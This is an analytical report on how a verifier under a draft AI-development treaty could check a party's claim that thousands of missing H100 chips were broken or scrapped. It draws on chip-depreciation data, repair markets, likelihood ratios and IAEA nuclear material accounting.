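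Many owners are short of power. By the end of September, CoreWeave had only 1.7 of its 4.6 contracted gigawatts running. But new chips don't fit in every building. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, Nvidia's newest racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, while older halls typically provide about 20 kilowatts per rack and use air cooling. Those halls have no better use than running old chips. An owner that removes H100s from a modern hall can therefore move them to an older hall or sell them to someone who has one.

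### How long owners keep AI chips

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all use roughly five or six years. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025). Meta moved from five years to five and a half in January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

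Amazon did the opposite that month, shortening the life of some of its equipment from six years to five. It had lengthened the life of its servers from five years to six in 2024 (Amazon, 2026). *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, from the same filing, attributes the shortening to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and puts the extra depreciation for 2025 at $1.4 billion.

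The investor Michael Burry thinks these periods are too long. He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that A100s sold six years ago still run at full utilization. CoreWeave says it rebooked a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price when their contract ended, and it has rented out some A100s until 2029, nine years after that model came out. Nvidia and CoreWeave both profit if people believe that chips last, but CoreWeave's contracts are better evidence than opinions about how long chips last.

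Burry could still be right about the profits. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that old chips can work well while the accounts depreciate them too slowly, and that the investment can be a poor one either way. The critics in Fortune call a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs plus a share of its purchase price. The owner of such a chip made a bad purchase but still makes more money by running it than by switching it off. A verifier therefore doesn't need to settle the accounting dispute.

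A chip can also stay installed after its depreciation period ends. Amazon includes fully depreciated equipment in the $172 billion of servers and networking gear on its books, but doesn't say how much. Outsiders can learn little more from other companies' accounts. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* reports that the largest technology companies don't list depreciation separately on their income statements, and that new rules requiring more detail won't apply to most companies until 2028.

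The dates when cloud companies stop offering a chip are closer to what a verifier needs. By Zeoli's count, Google Cloud switched off its last P100s nine years after that chip came out, Microsoft's Azure dropped the V100 after eight years, and both dropped the K80 after about seven. These figures count from each model's release, and the companies may have bought some chips late and removed others early, so the average chip probably served for less time. Even so, a party that retired thousands of H100s within three years did so very early by comparison.

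In late 2024 Amazon decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early and recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges, according to a filing quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether any of this equipment contained AI chips, or whether Amazon destroyed it.

### What a used or broken chip is worth

After removing a working chip, the owner should shred it only if selling it would cost more than the buyer would pay. Few used AI chips are sold publicly, so the price has to be estimated. A buyer who wanted a 15% return would pay up to about $27,000 today for a chip and its share of the server if together they would earn $12,000 a year for three more years.

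Chinese prices are higher because US export controls limit supply. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* puts the 2025 black-market price of an H100 at $45,000 to $53,000. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes paid $1.7 million for 56 restricted Nvidia chips, or about $30,000 each. *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a September 2026 report from the Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), includes a quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server. That is about $59,000 per chip at the mid-2025 exchange rate, although SMM warns that one quote can't represent the market.

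A buyer would need 40 months to earn back that price at the highest rent in the same report, 85,000 yuan a month, not counting electricity. Anyone who pays that much must expect the server to remain useful for years. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a Chinese provider has offered H100 servers on a five-year lease, though nobody had signed the contract yet.

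A broken chip is worth something if somebody can fix it. A buyer could pay up to

qW − F

where W is the price of a working chip, q the chance that the repair succeeds, and F the repair fee, which the buyer pays either way. The table uses $45,000 for W and $2,800 for F, the top of one Chinese repair shop's price range. The two values of q are invented.

| Condition of the H100 | Approximate value in China |
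|---|---|
| Working | $45,000–59,000 |
| Broken, 50% chance of repair | $19,700 |
| Broken, 10% chance of repair | $1,700 |
| Scrap metal | At most a few hundred dollars |

The last row assumes that a board contains at most about a gram of gold. At these prices, repair attempts are profitable if more than about one in 16 succeeds. Even a chip that can't be repaired may have memory worth salvaging, so an owner who wants money has little reason to send an intact board to a smelter.

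### The repair trade in China

BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen firms that repair AI chips Nvidia may not sell in China. Two of them, in Shenzhen, said they mostly repaired H100s. One had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it began working on AI chips in late 2024, and could handle up to 500 a month. It tested repaired chips under data-center conditions in a room with space for 256 servers, and charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip. The other could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of a chip's original price.

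The repair firms' work included diagnosing and repairing faults in circuit boards and memory, fixing fans and replacing broken parts. The firms were anonymous and had an incentive to overstate how much work they had, and the report gives no success rate. Nvidia said that using restricted chips without its support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". But customers probably wouldn't keep paying for repairs that rarely worked.

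Owners of smuggled chips have a stronger reason than other owners to repair broken ones, because they can't use Nvidia's warranty, which normally lasts three years, or easily buy replacements (Tom's Hardware, *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*). A party that expects to lose access to new chips would have the same reason.

The repair trade is large enough to matter in the worked case. The party can be expected to have 3,000 to 8,700 chips fail over three years, and the two Shenzhen firms could process that many in four to thirteen months at full capacity. If they fixed a third of them, 1,000 to 2,900 chips that the party had truthfully reported as broken would work again. So even if a verifier accepts that the number of failures is realistic, they still need to ask where the broken chips went.

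### Honest reasons to destroy a working chip

At an estimated $27,000 each, a party that shredded 3,300 to 9,000 working H100s would lose $90 million to $250 million. The loss would be larger in China, where smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, according to Epoch AI. An owner who shreds working chips this valuable should expect questions, but may have good answers.

Data security is a common reason for destroying working chips. A bank or a military laboratory may have a rule that no equipment leaves the building intact. But most owners could destroy the drives and sell the rest, because the chips keep no data once unplugged. The explanation is believable if the written rule covers whole servers and the owner has applied it to all its equipment for years. It is much less believable if the owner sold its older servers and shredded only the H100s.

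A contract can also require the owner to destroy chips. A lender, a government customer or a supplier offering a discount might insist on this to keep the chips off the second-hand market. The verifier can ask to see the contract and check with the other party, which should have demanded proof that the chips were destroyed.

Export controls stop law-abiding owners from selling to the buyers who would pay most. An owner in Malaysia might worry that a dealer would resell its chips to China and that prosecutors would then pursue the original seller. Shredding a few dozen chips to avoid that risk could be reasonable. An owner with several thousand could instead afford lawyers and an export license, or sell the chips to a large American cloud company.

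Lack of power is the best reason to remove working chips, but a poor reason to destroy them, because the owner could store them until it had more electricity. If chip prices rose in the meantime, it might profit from waiting.

### Testing the claim in the worked case

The party still runs 88,000 H100s of the same model and age, so it must explain why several thousand identical chips weren't worth running. An owner who retires chips for economic reasons should therefore retire them by site. It might empty a whole hall to make room for newer racks, or close a building when its lease ends, as Oak Ridge switched off all of Titan at once. It would have no economic reason to take a few working chips from every rack, although that is a good way to disguise theft as breakage.

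Emptying a data hall leaves evidence outside the owner's files. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 3,300 to 9,000 H100s use 4.6 to 12.6 megawatts. Removing them should have cut the site's electricity use by about that much, unless newer chips used the freed power. In that case, the owner would have invoices for new racks and probably for new cooling equipment. If an owner says it needed the power but neither installed new equipment nor cut its electricity use, it hasn't explained the removal.

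The accounts should also record a loss. A chip that cost $40,000 to install, depreciated evenly over six years, has a book value of $20,000 after three. An owner that scrapped 3,300 to 9,000 of them at that point would write off $66 million to $180 million. A very large company might not report that separately to investors, but its internal asset register and tax records should show it. The write-off doesn't prove the chips were destroyed, because a company that hid them could claim the same loss and perhaps save some tax.

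The best evidence would be a record of the party's decision to destroy the chips instead of selling them. An honest company about to scrap $90 million of chips would normally have asked dealers for offers, compared them with the cost of storage, and had a senior manager sign the decision. The dealers would remember being asked about several thousand H100s. The verifier could also check the company's reasoning against rents at the time.

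Any chips the party sold belong under "transferred" in the accounts, and the buyer should be able to show them to an inspector. If the party can produce neither a buyer nor a record of why it turned buyers away, the verifier should leave the 3,300 to 9,000 chips under "unaccounted for", even if the party can prove it removed them from the racks.

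## How many chips could still be hidden after all the checks

In the worked case, the verifier has recyclers' records for 10,000 of the 12,000 missing chips, an estimate of how many chips should have broken, and perhaps some inspections and satellite searches. None of this is conclusive. To combine the evidence, the verifier has to estimate how much more likely each piece would be if the party had hidden the chips than if it had scrapped them.

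### Weighing the evidence

Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if hidden ÷ chance of the evidence if scrapped

The verifier multiplies its odds by this ratio. A 30% suspicion means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.86, which is a suspicion of 46%. The table applies this calculation to the 2,000 chips without a recycler's record. All the percentages are invented, including a few from earlier examples.

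| Evidence | Chance if hidden | Chance if scrapped | Ratio | Suspicion afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 30% |
| No recycler's record | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| Clean sample of the other 10,000 chips | Same | Same | 1 | 46% |
| Search finds no hidden site | 70% | 100% | 0.7 | 38% |
| No chip reappears | 95% | 100% | 0.95 | 36% |
| Logs show faults before the chips left service | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 19% |

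The clean sample doesn't affect the suspicion because it didn't include these 2,000 chips. The logs lower the suspicion most, but they are the party's own records. If the verifier decides that a cheat could produce such logs as easily as an honest owner, their likelihood ratio becomes 1 and the suspicion returns to 36%.

Governments can agree on the ratios even if they start with different levels of suspicion. A friendly government that started at 10% would end at about 6%, and a hostile one that started at 60% would end at about 44%. Their remaining disagreement would come only from how much they trusted the party at the start.

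### Records copied from one another

The verifier can multiply these ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose an owner's list of serial numbers has a 90% chance of matching the recycler's intake scan if the owner is honest, and a 30% chance if the owner is cheating. A match then lowers the verifier's suspicion of cheating from 30% to 12.5%. If the packing list and the certificate of destruction also match, and the verifier treats each as independent evidence of the same strength, the suspicion falls to 1.6%.

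But perhaps the owner emailed the recycler a spreadsheet, and the recycler's staff pasted it into all three documents. The documents would then match whether or not any chips had arrived, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the suspicion should still be 30%.

The general rule is

chance of A and B = chance of A × chance of B given A

so the verifier has to judge each new document in light of the ones it has already seen. If there is an even chance that the staff copied the list instead of scanning the load, a match between the owner's list and the intake scan lowers the suspicion only to 23%.

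A verifier can sometimes tell when a recycler has copied the owner's list of serial numbers. Two people who separately record 10,000 serial numbers will make different mistakes, so a recycler's list that repeats the owner's typing errors probably came from the owner. A perfect match between two long lists is also a reason to investigate further.

Different searches can also miss the same chips. Neither power monitoring nor waiting for chips to reappear would reveal chips in storage, so a verifier who suspects storage should give less weight to both results.

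### The IAEA's "material unaccounted for"

Nuclear inspectors have been dealing with unexplained shortfalls for decades. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines "material unaccounted for", or MUF, as the difference between what a site should hold according to its books and what a physical inventory finds:

MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

Plants that handle uranium or plutonium in bulk, for example as powder or liquid, should expect a nonzero MUF (material unaccounted for), because every measurement has some error. The IAEA publishes the errors it expects when such a plant accounts for its material, as standard deviations relative to the amount of material. They range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 25% for waste stores, with 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 4% for scrap stores, so discarded material is the hardest to measure here too.

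Inspectors combine the errors into a standard deviation for the whole balance, σ, and typically raise an alarm if MUF is more than two or three σ from zero. If nothing is missing, false alarms would occur about 4.6% of the time at two σ and 0.3% at three. The IAEA generally keeps this rate small, and gives 1% as an example.

This can let a serious theft go undetected. Suppose a plant reprocesses 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a 1% error, so σ is 10 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. If a thief took 8 kilograms, the measured loss would exceed two σ only about 12% of the time and three σ about 1% of the time. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as accounts.

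Repeating the measurements reduces random errors, which tend to average out, but not systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, which are the same every time. Collecting more copies of an owner's serial list doesn't help either, because any error in the list will be in every copy.

### What carries over to chips

The IAEA says material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero at sites that hold only countable items, and that any other figure indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that should be investigated. Chips are countable, so applying the tolerances for bulk material to them would be wrong. If a verifier assumed a standard deviation of 1% on a fleet of 100,000 chips and set the alarm at three standard deviations, or 3,000 chips, the party could lose 2,999 without triggering it.

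But a MUF of zero isn't reassuring if the verifier has to take the decreases on trust. On the party's own figures, the worked case gives

MUF = (0 + 100,000 − 12,000) − 88,000 = 0

The IAEA calls unverified discards and similar entries "MUF tuners", because a cheat can use them to set MUF to whatever figure it wants.

The IAEA also distinguishes two ways to conceal a theft. In "diversion into MUF", the cheat lets the records show that material is missing and hopes inspectors will blame measurement error. In "diversion into D", the cheat falsifies the records, so inspectors have to examine the material itself to detect the theft. The 2,000 unrecorded chips could be diversion into MUF, with bad recordkeeping as the excuse instead of measurement error. Any false certificates among the other 10,000 would be diversion into D. A verifier therefore needs both a complete count and a sample of the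 recorded chips.

A third useful idea is "retained waste", meaning material that an operator can't recover for now but keeps in storage. It leaves the ordinary inventory but stays under safeguards. A register could treat broken chips the same way, so an owner could write them off without anyone losing track of them.

The expected number of failures is the only part of the chip accounts that behaves like a bulk measurement, and its main error is systematic. Suppose a verifier assumes that 2% of H100s fail each year and sets an alarm that should go off for only 1% of honest owners. For 100,000 chips over three years, the alarm would go off at about 6,050 failures. An honest owner whose chips failed at 2.1% a year would have a more than 90% chance of triggering it. The verifier shouldn't claim a 1% false-alarm rate unless it knows the failure rate far more precisely than anyone now does.

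### The answer in the worked case

The party can't have hidden more working chips than the evidence leaves open, and it can't have hidden more than still work. The highest possible number is therefore the smaller of two totals:

most hidden working chips = min(N + F, M − B + R)

N is the number of chips without records, and F is the number with records that could be false. M is the number of missing chips, B is how many of those broke, and R is how many of the broken ones were repaired.

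In the favorable case, the recyclers are honest and kept the remains, and inspectors have checked 300 chips without finding a substitute. N is then 2,000 and F is at most about 100, with 95% confidence, for a total of up to about 2,100. At failure rates of 1% to 3% a year, about 3,300 to 9,000 missing chips should still have worked. This is more than 2,100, so up to about 2,100 working chips could still be hidden.

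If all the recyclers colluded with the party, their records are worthless and all 12,000 chips are unaccounted for. By the failure estimate, at most 3,300 to 9,000 of them would still work. If someone also repaired a third of the broken chips, that range rises to 6,200 to 10,000. The low end rises more because a fleet with more failures has more chips to repair.

The next table starts from the favorable case and changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how long the working chips would take to reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10^24 operations.

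| Changed assumption | Chips left open | Possibly working | Days to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,100 | 2,100 | 5.6 |
| Sellers confirm that 1,500 unrecorded chips were returned | 600 | 600 | 19 |
| Inspectors check 1,000 remains instead of 300 | 2,030 | 2,030 | 5.8 |
| Inspectors would notice only one substitute in ten | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3.9 |
| The party bought 1,000 chips that the verifier doesn't know about | 3,100 | 3,100 | 3.8 |
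| Inspectors counted 2,000 chips in service twice | 4,100 | 4,100 | 2.9 |
| Chips failed at 4% a year and nobody repaired any | 2,100 | 470 | 25 |
| All the recyclers colluded | 12,000 | 3,300–9,000 | 1.3–3.5 |

Checking another 700 remains would rule out only about 70 hidden chips. The verifier's time would be much better spent tracing the 2,000 unrecorded chips or investigating who controls the recyclers. The figure of 88,000 chips in service could also be too high, because a party with several data centers could move servers between them and have the same chips counted twice, unless inspectors read each chip's device identity. The IAEA sometimes inspects several facilities at about the same time to prevent operators from lending each other material in this way.

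The 2,100 is an upper limit, not a best guess. Suppose a verifier sees a 75% chance that the party hid nothing, a 20% chance that it hid 2,100 chips, and a 5% chance that it colluded with its recyclers and hid 9,000. The average is 870, but the party didn't hide 870 chips in any of these cases. An insurer could use the average to set a premium, but a state worried about a secret training run would care more about the 25% chance that the party hid at least 2,100.

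### When 2,100 chips matter

The times in the table are for chips running at full rated speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second, so 1,000 of them need

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.01 million seconds

or just under 12 days, which matches the draft's own figure. Real training runs usually fall well short of the rated speed. If the party managed 40% of it, 2,100 chips would need two weeks instead of 5.6 days. That would still be a short time for inspectors to notice anything.

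The draft also sets a lower cap, of 10^23 operations, on further training of models that existed when the treaty began. A party using 2,100 H100s at full speed to train an existing model further would reach that cap in about 13 hours.

A verifier could work out a significant quantity for chips, as the IAEA does for plutonium:

significant number of chips = training limit ÷ (speed per chip × time before anyone would notice)

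If hidden chips could run for 90 days before anyone noticed, 130 H100s at full speed would be enough to reach a limit of 10^24 operations. The 2,100 chips are 16 times that number. The 100 possible false records could account for most of the 130, so the party could leave only about 30 other chips unexplained. With a limit of 10^26 operations, it would take 13,000 chips, and 2,100 is less than a sixth of that.

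| Training limit (operations) | 16 H100s | 2,100 H100s | 12,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 73 days | 13 hours | 2 hours |
| 10^24 | 2 years | 5.6 days | 23 hours |
| 10^25 | 20 years | 8 weeks | 10 days |
| 10^26 | 200 years | 18 months | 14 weeks |

The 2,100 chips are also 131 times the draft's 16-chip threshold for monitoring a cluster. A cheating party might split the chips into 132 clusters in different buildings, each lawful on its own, but the draft's definition would count them as one cluster if the party networked them to work together.

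By today's standards, 2,100 H100s are a small cluster. Meta used almost eight times as many to train Llama 3 in 2024, and the 1.7 gigawatts that CoreWeave had running in September 2026 could power about 1.2 million H100s. A party with 2,100 chips couldn't keep up with the leading AI companies, but it could still train a capable model, because the draft's limit is below the amount of computation used to train some strong models of 2025. According to the drafters, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which 2,100 H100s could perform in about 22 days.

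Under export controls, the same 2,100 chips would be a small part of the smuggling problem. Their computing power is about 0.3% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A prosecutor would still care, since the chips would have cost about $65 million new.

Hidden chips may also matter less than unmonitored time on declared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which a data center's operator registers what its chips do and then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 281,000 H100-hours at full speed, which the party's 88,000 declared chips supply in a little over three hours. To rule out a single banned run over a year, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.9% of the chips' time. Finding the last 2,100 hidden chips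 would add little to a treaty that lacks very good monitoring of declared ones.

### False alarms

A verifier that investigates many owners will sometimes accuse an honest one. Suppose it tests 200 large owners, two of whom are cheating, with a test that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest owners. It should expect about two true alarms and two false ones, so it shouldn't treat an alarm as proof of cheating.

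A test based on missing paperwork would be much worse, flagging 59 honest owners if 30% of them can't document all their scrapped chips. The verifier could flag fewer by ignoring small gaps, but owners would soon learn how large a gap it ignores. The IAEA also adds up MUF over successive periods, because a cheat can take a little at a time. Losing 167 chips a quarter might seem like ordinary carelessness, but over three years it adds up to about 2,000.

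A party that is hiding chips can always blame an ambiguous shortfall on a technician's mistake or a lost file. If the verifier accepts such excuses too easily, the checks stop deterring anyone, but if it treats every clerical error as a violation, honest parties will leave the agreement. The two sides can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which shortfalls require an explanation, how long the party has to provide one, and what happens if it can't.

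Even weak checks can deter a slow violation if they happen often. At its lowest standard verification level, the IAEA aims for a 20% chance of detection. Five independent checks at that level would have a 67% chance of catching a party that had to stay hidden through all of them. They are less useful against a six-day training run, which might finish before the first check.

### From an explanation to an inspection

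The IAEA takes several steps between noticing a shortfall and concluding that a state has cheated. When records conflict with each other or with what inspectors see, it calls this a "discrepancy" and looks for an innocent explanation. If it can't find one, it may conclude that material is missing. A more serious problem, such as a large inventory difference or a state's refusal to let inspectors in, may be an "anomaly". States must also send the IAEA a special report when they lose more than a specified amount of material.

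A chip verifier could copy most of this. It might give the party 30 days to trace the 2,000 chips through sellers, carriers and bank records. The verifier should give more weight to explanations for scattered groups of chips if the party offers them before it knows what the verifier has learned from the sellers.

If part of the gap remains, the party might offer to give up other chips instead. Similarly, under IAEA agreements that cover only specified items, a state can sometimes free one lot of nuclear material from safeguards by placing another lot under them, which is called substitution. Comprehensive agreements, which already cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, don't have this option. For chips, an exchange would make sense under a rule that limits the total number each side may own. The party could surrender 2,100 working H100s, and its total would then be within the limit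 even if it had hidden 2,100 others. But surrendering declared chips wouldn't stop it from using hidden ones for a banned training run.

The verifier may then want to search a particular place. The IAEA can seek a special inspection if it decides that a state's explanations and the results of routine inspections are inadequate, but it has to consult the state first. In the draft treaty, the Executive Council approves "challenge inspections". The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and its proactive decisions require consensus. If approving an inspection counts as such a decision, either country could block one on its own territory. Both would still use their own intelligence agencies to check on each other, which would provide some protection.

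The verifier also has to choose where to carry out a challenge inspection. Suppose the verifier still puts the chance of hidden chips at 19%, as in the first table, and thinks there is a 40% chance that any hidden chips are at one particular site. Finding nothing there would lower the 19% to about 12%. Finding nothing at a second, less likely site would lower it by less. After a few such visits, the verifier would probably learn more from interviewing former employees.

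Inspections could also come too late. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in about 7 to 10 days, and it considers such times when planning how often to inspect. The 2,100 chips could finish their training run in less time than that. Inspectors who arrived a month later might still find the chips, but the party could already have copied the trained model elsewhere.

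### Who has to prove what

Two verifiers could agree on all the evidence in the worked case and still reach opposite decisions if they disagree about who has to prove what.

| Rule | Chips that count against the party |
|---|---|
| A chip counts as working until inspectors witness its destruction | 12,000 |
| The verifier accepts tested records, and the party must explain the rest | 2,100 |
| The verifier must show that a chip still exists | 0 |

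The same evidence can also reasonably lead to different conclusions, depending on how much certainty is required. If there is a 19% chance that the party hid the chips, a court asking whether it more likely than not did so would clear it, but a state that tolerates at most a 5% risk of a secret training run would not. The state might reasonably demand more access or keep its own precautions in place, but a 19% chance would be a poor basis for punishing the party.

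The draft treaty puts most of the burden on the party. It uses the first rule in the table and also presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's development limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. But that presumption applies only once somebody has shown that the limits were exceeded. The 2,100 missing chips would put the party in breach of the rules on keeping and destroying chips, but they wouldn't show that it had trained anything.

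The IAEA's practice is less strict than the draft. The agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use if a thorough evaluation finds no indication otherwise, so the state doesn't have to prove a negative. However, the agency lists being unable to meet a safeguards objective as a possible anomaly, "regardless of the reason". An honest state with poor records can therefore fail to get a clean report without being found guilty of anything. A chip verifier could likewise report that it had found no evidence of hidden chips but couldn't account for 2,100. Each government could then decide whether that was good enough for the rule it wanted to enforce.
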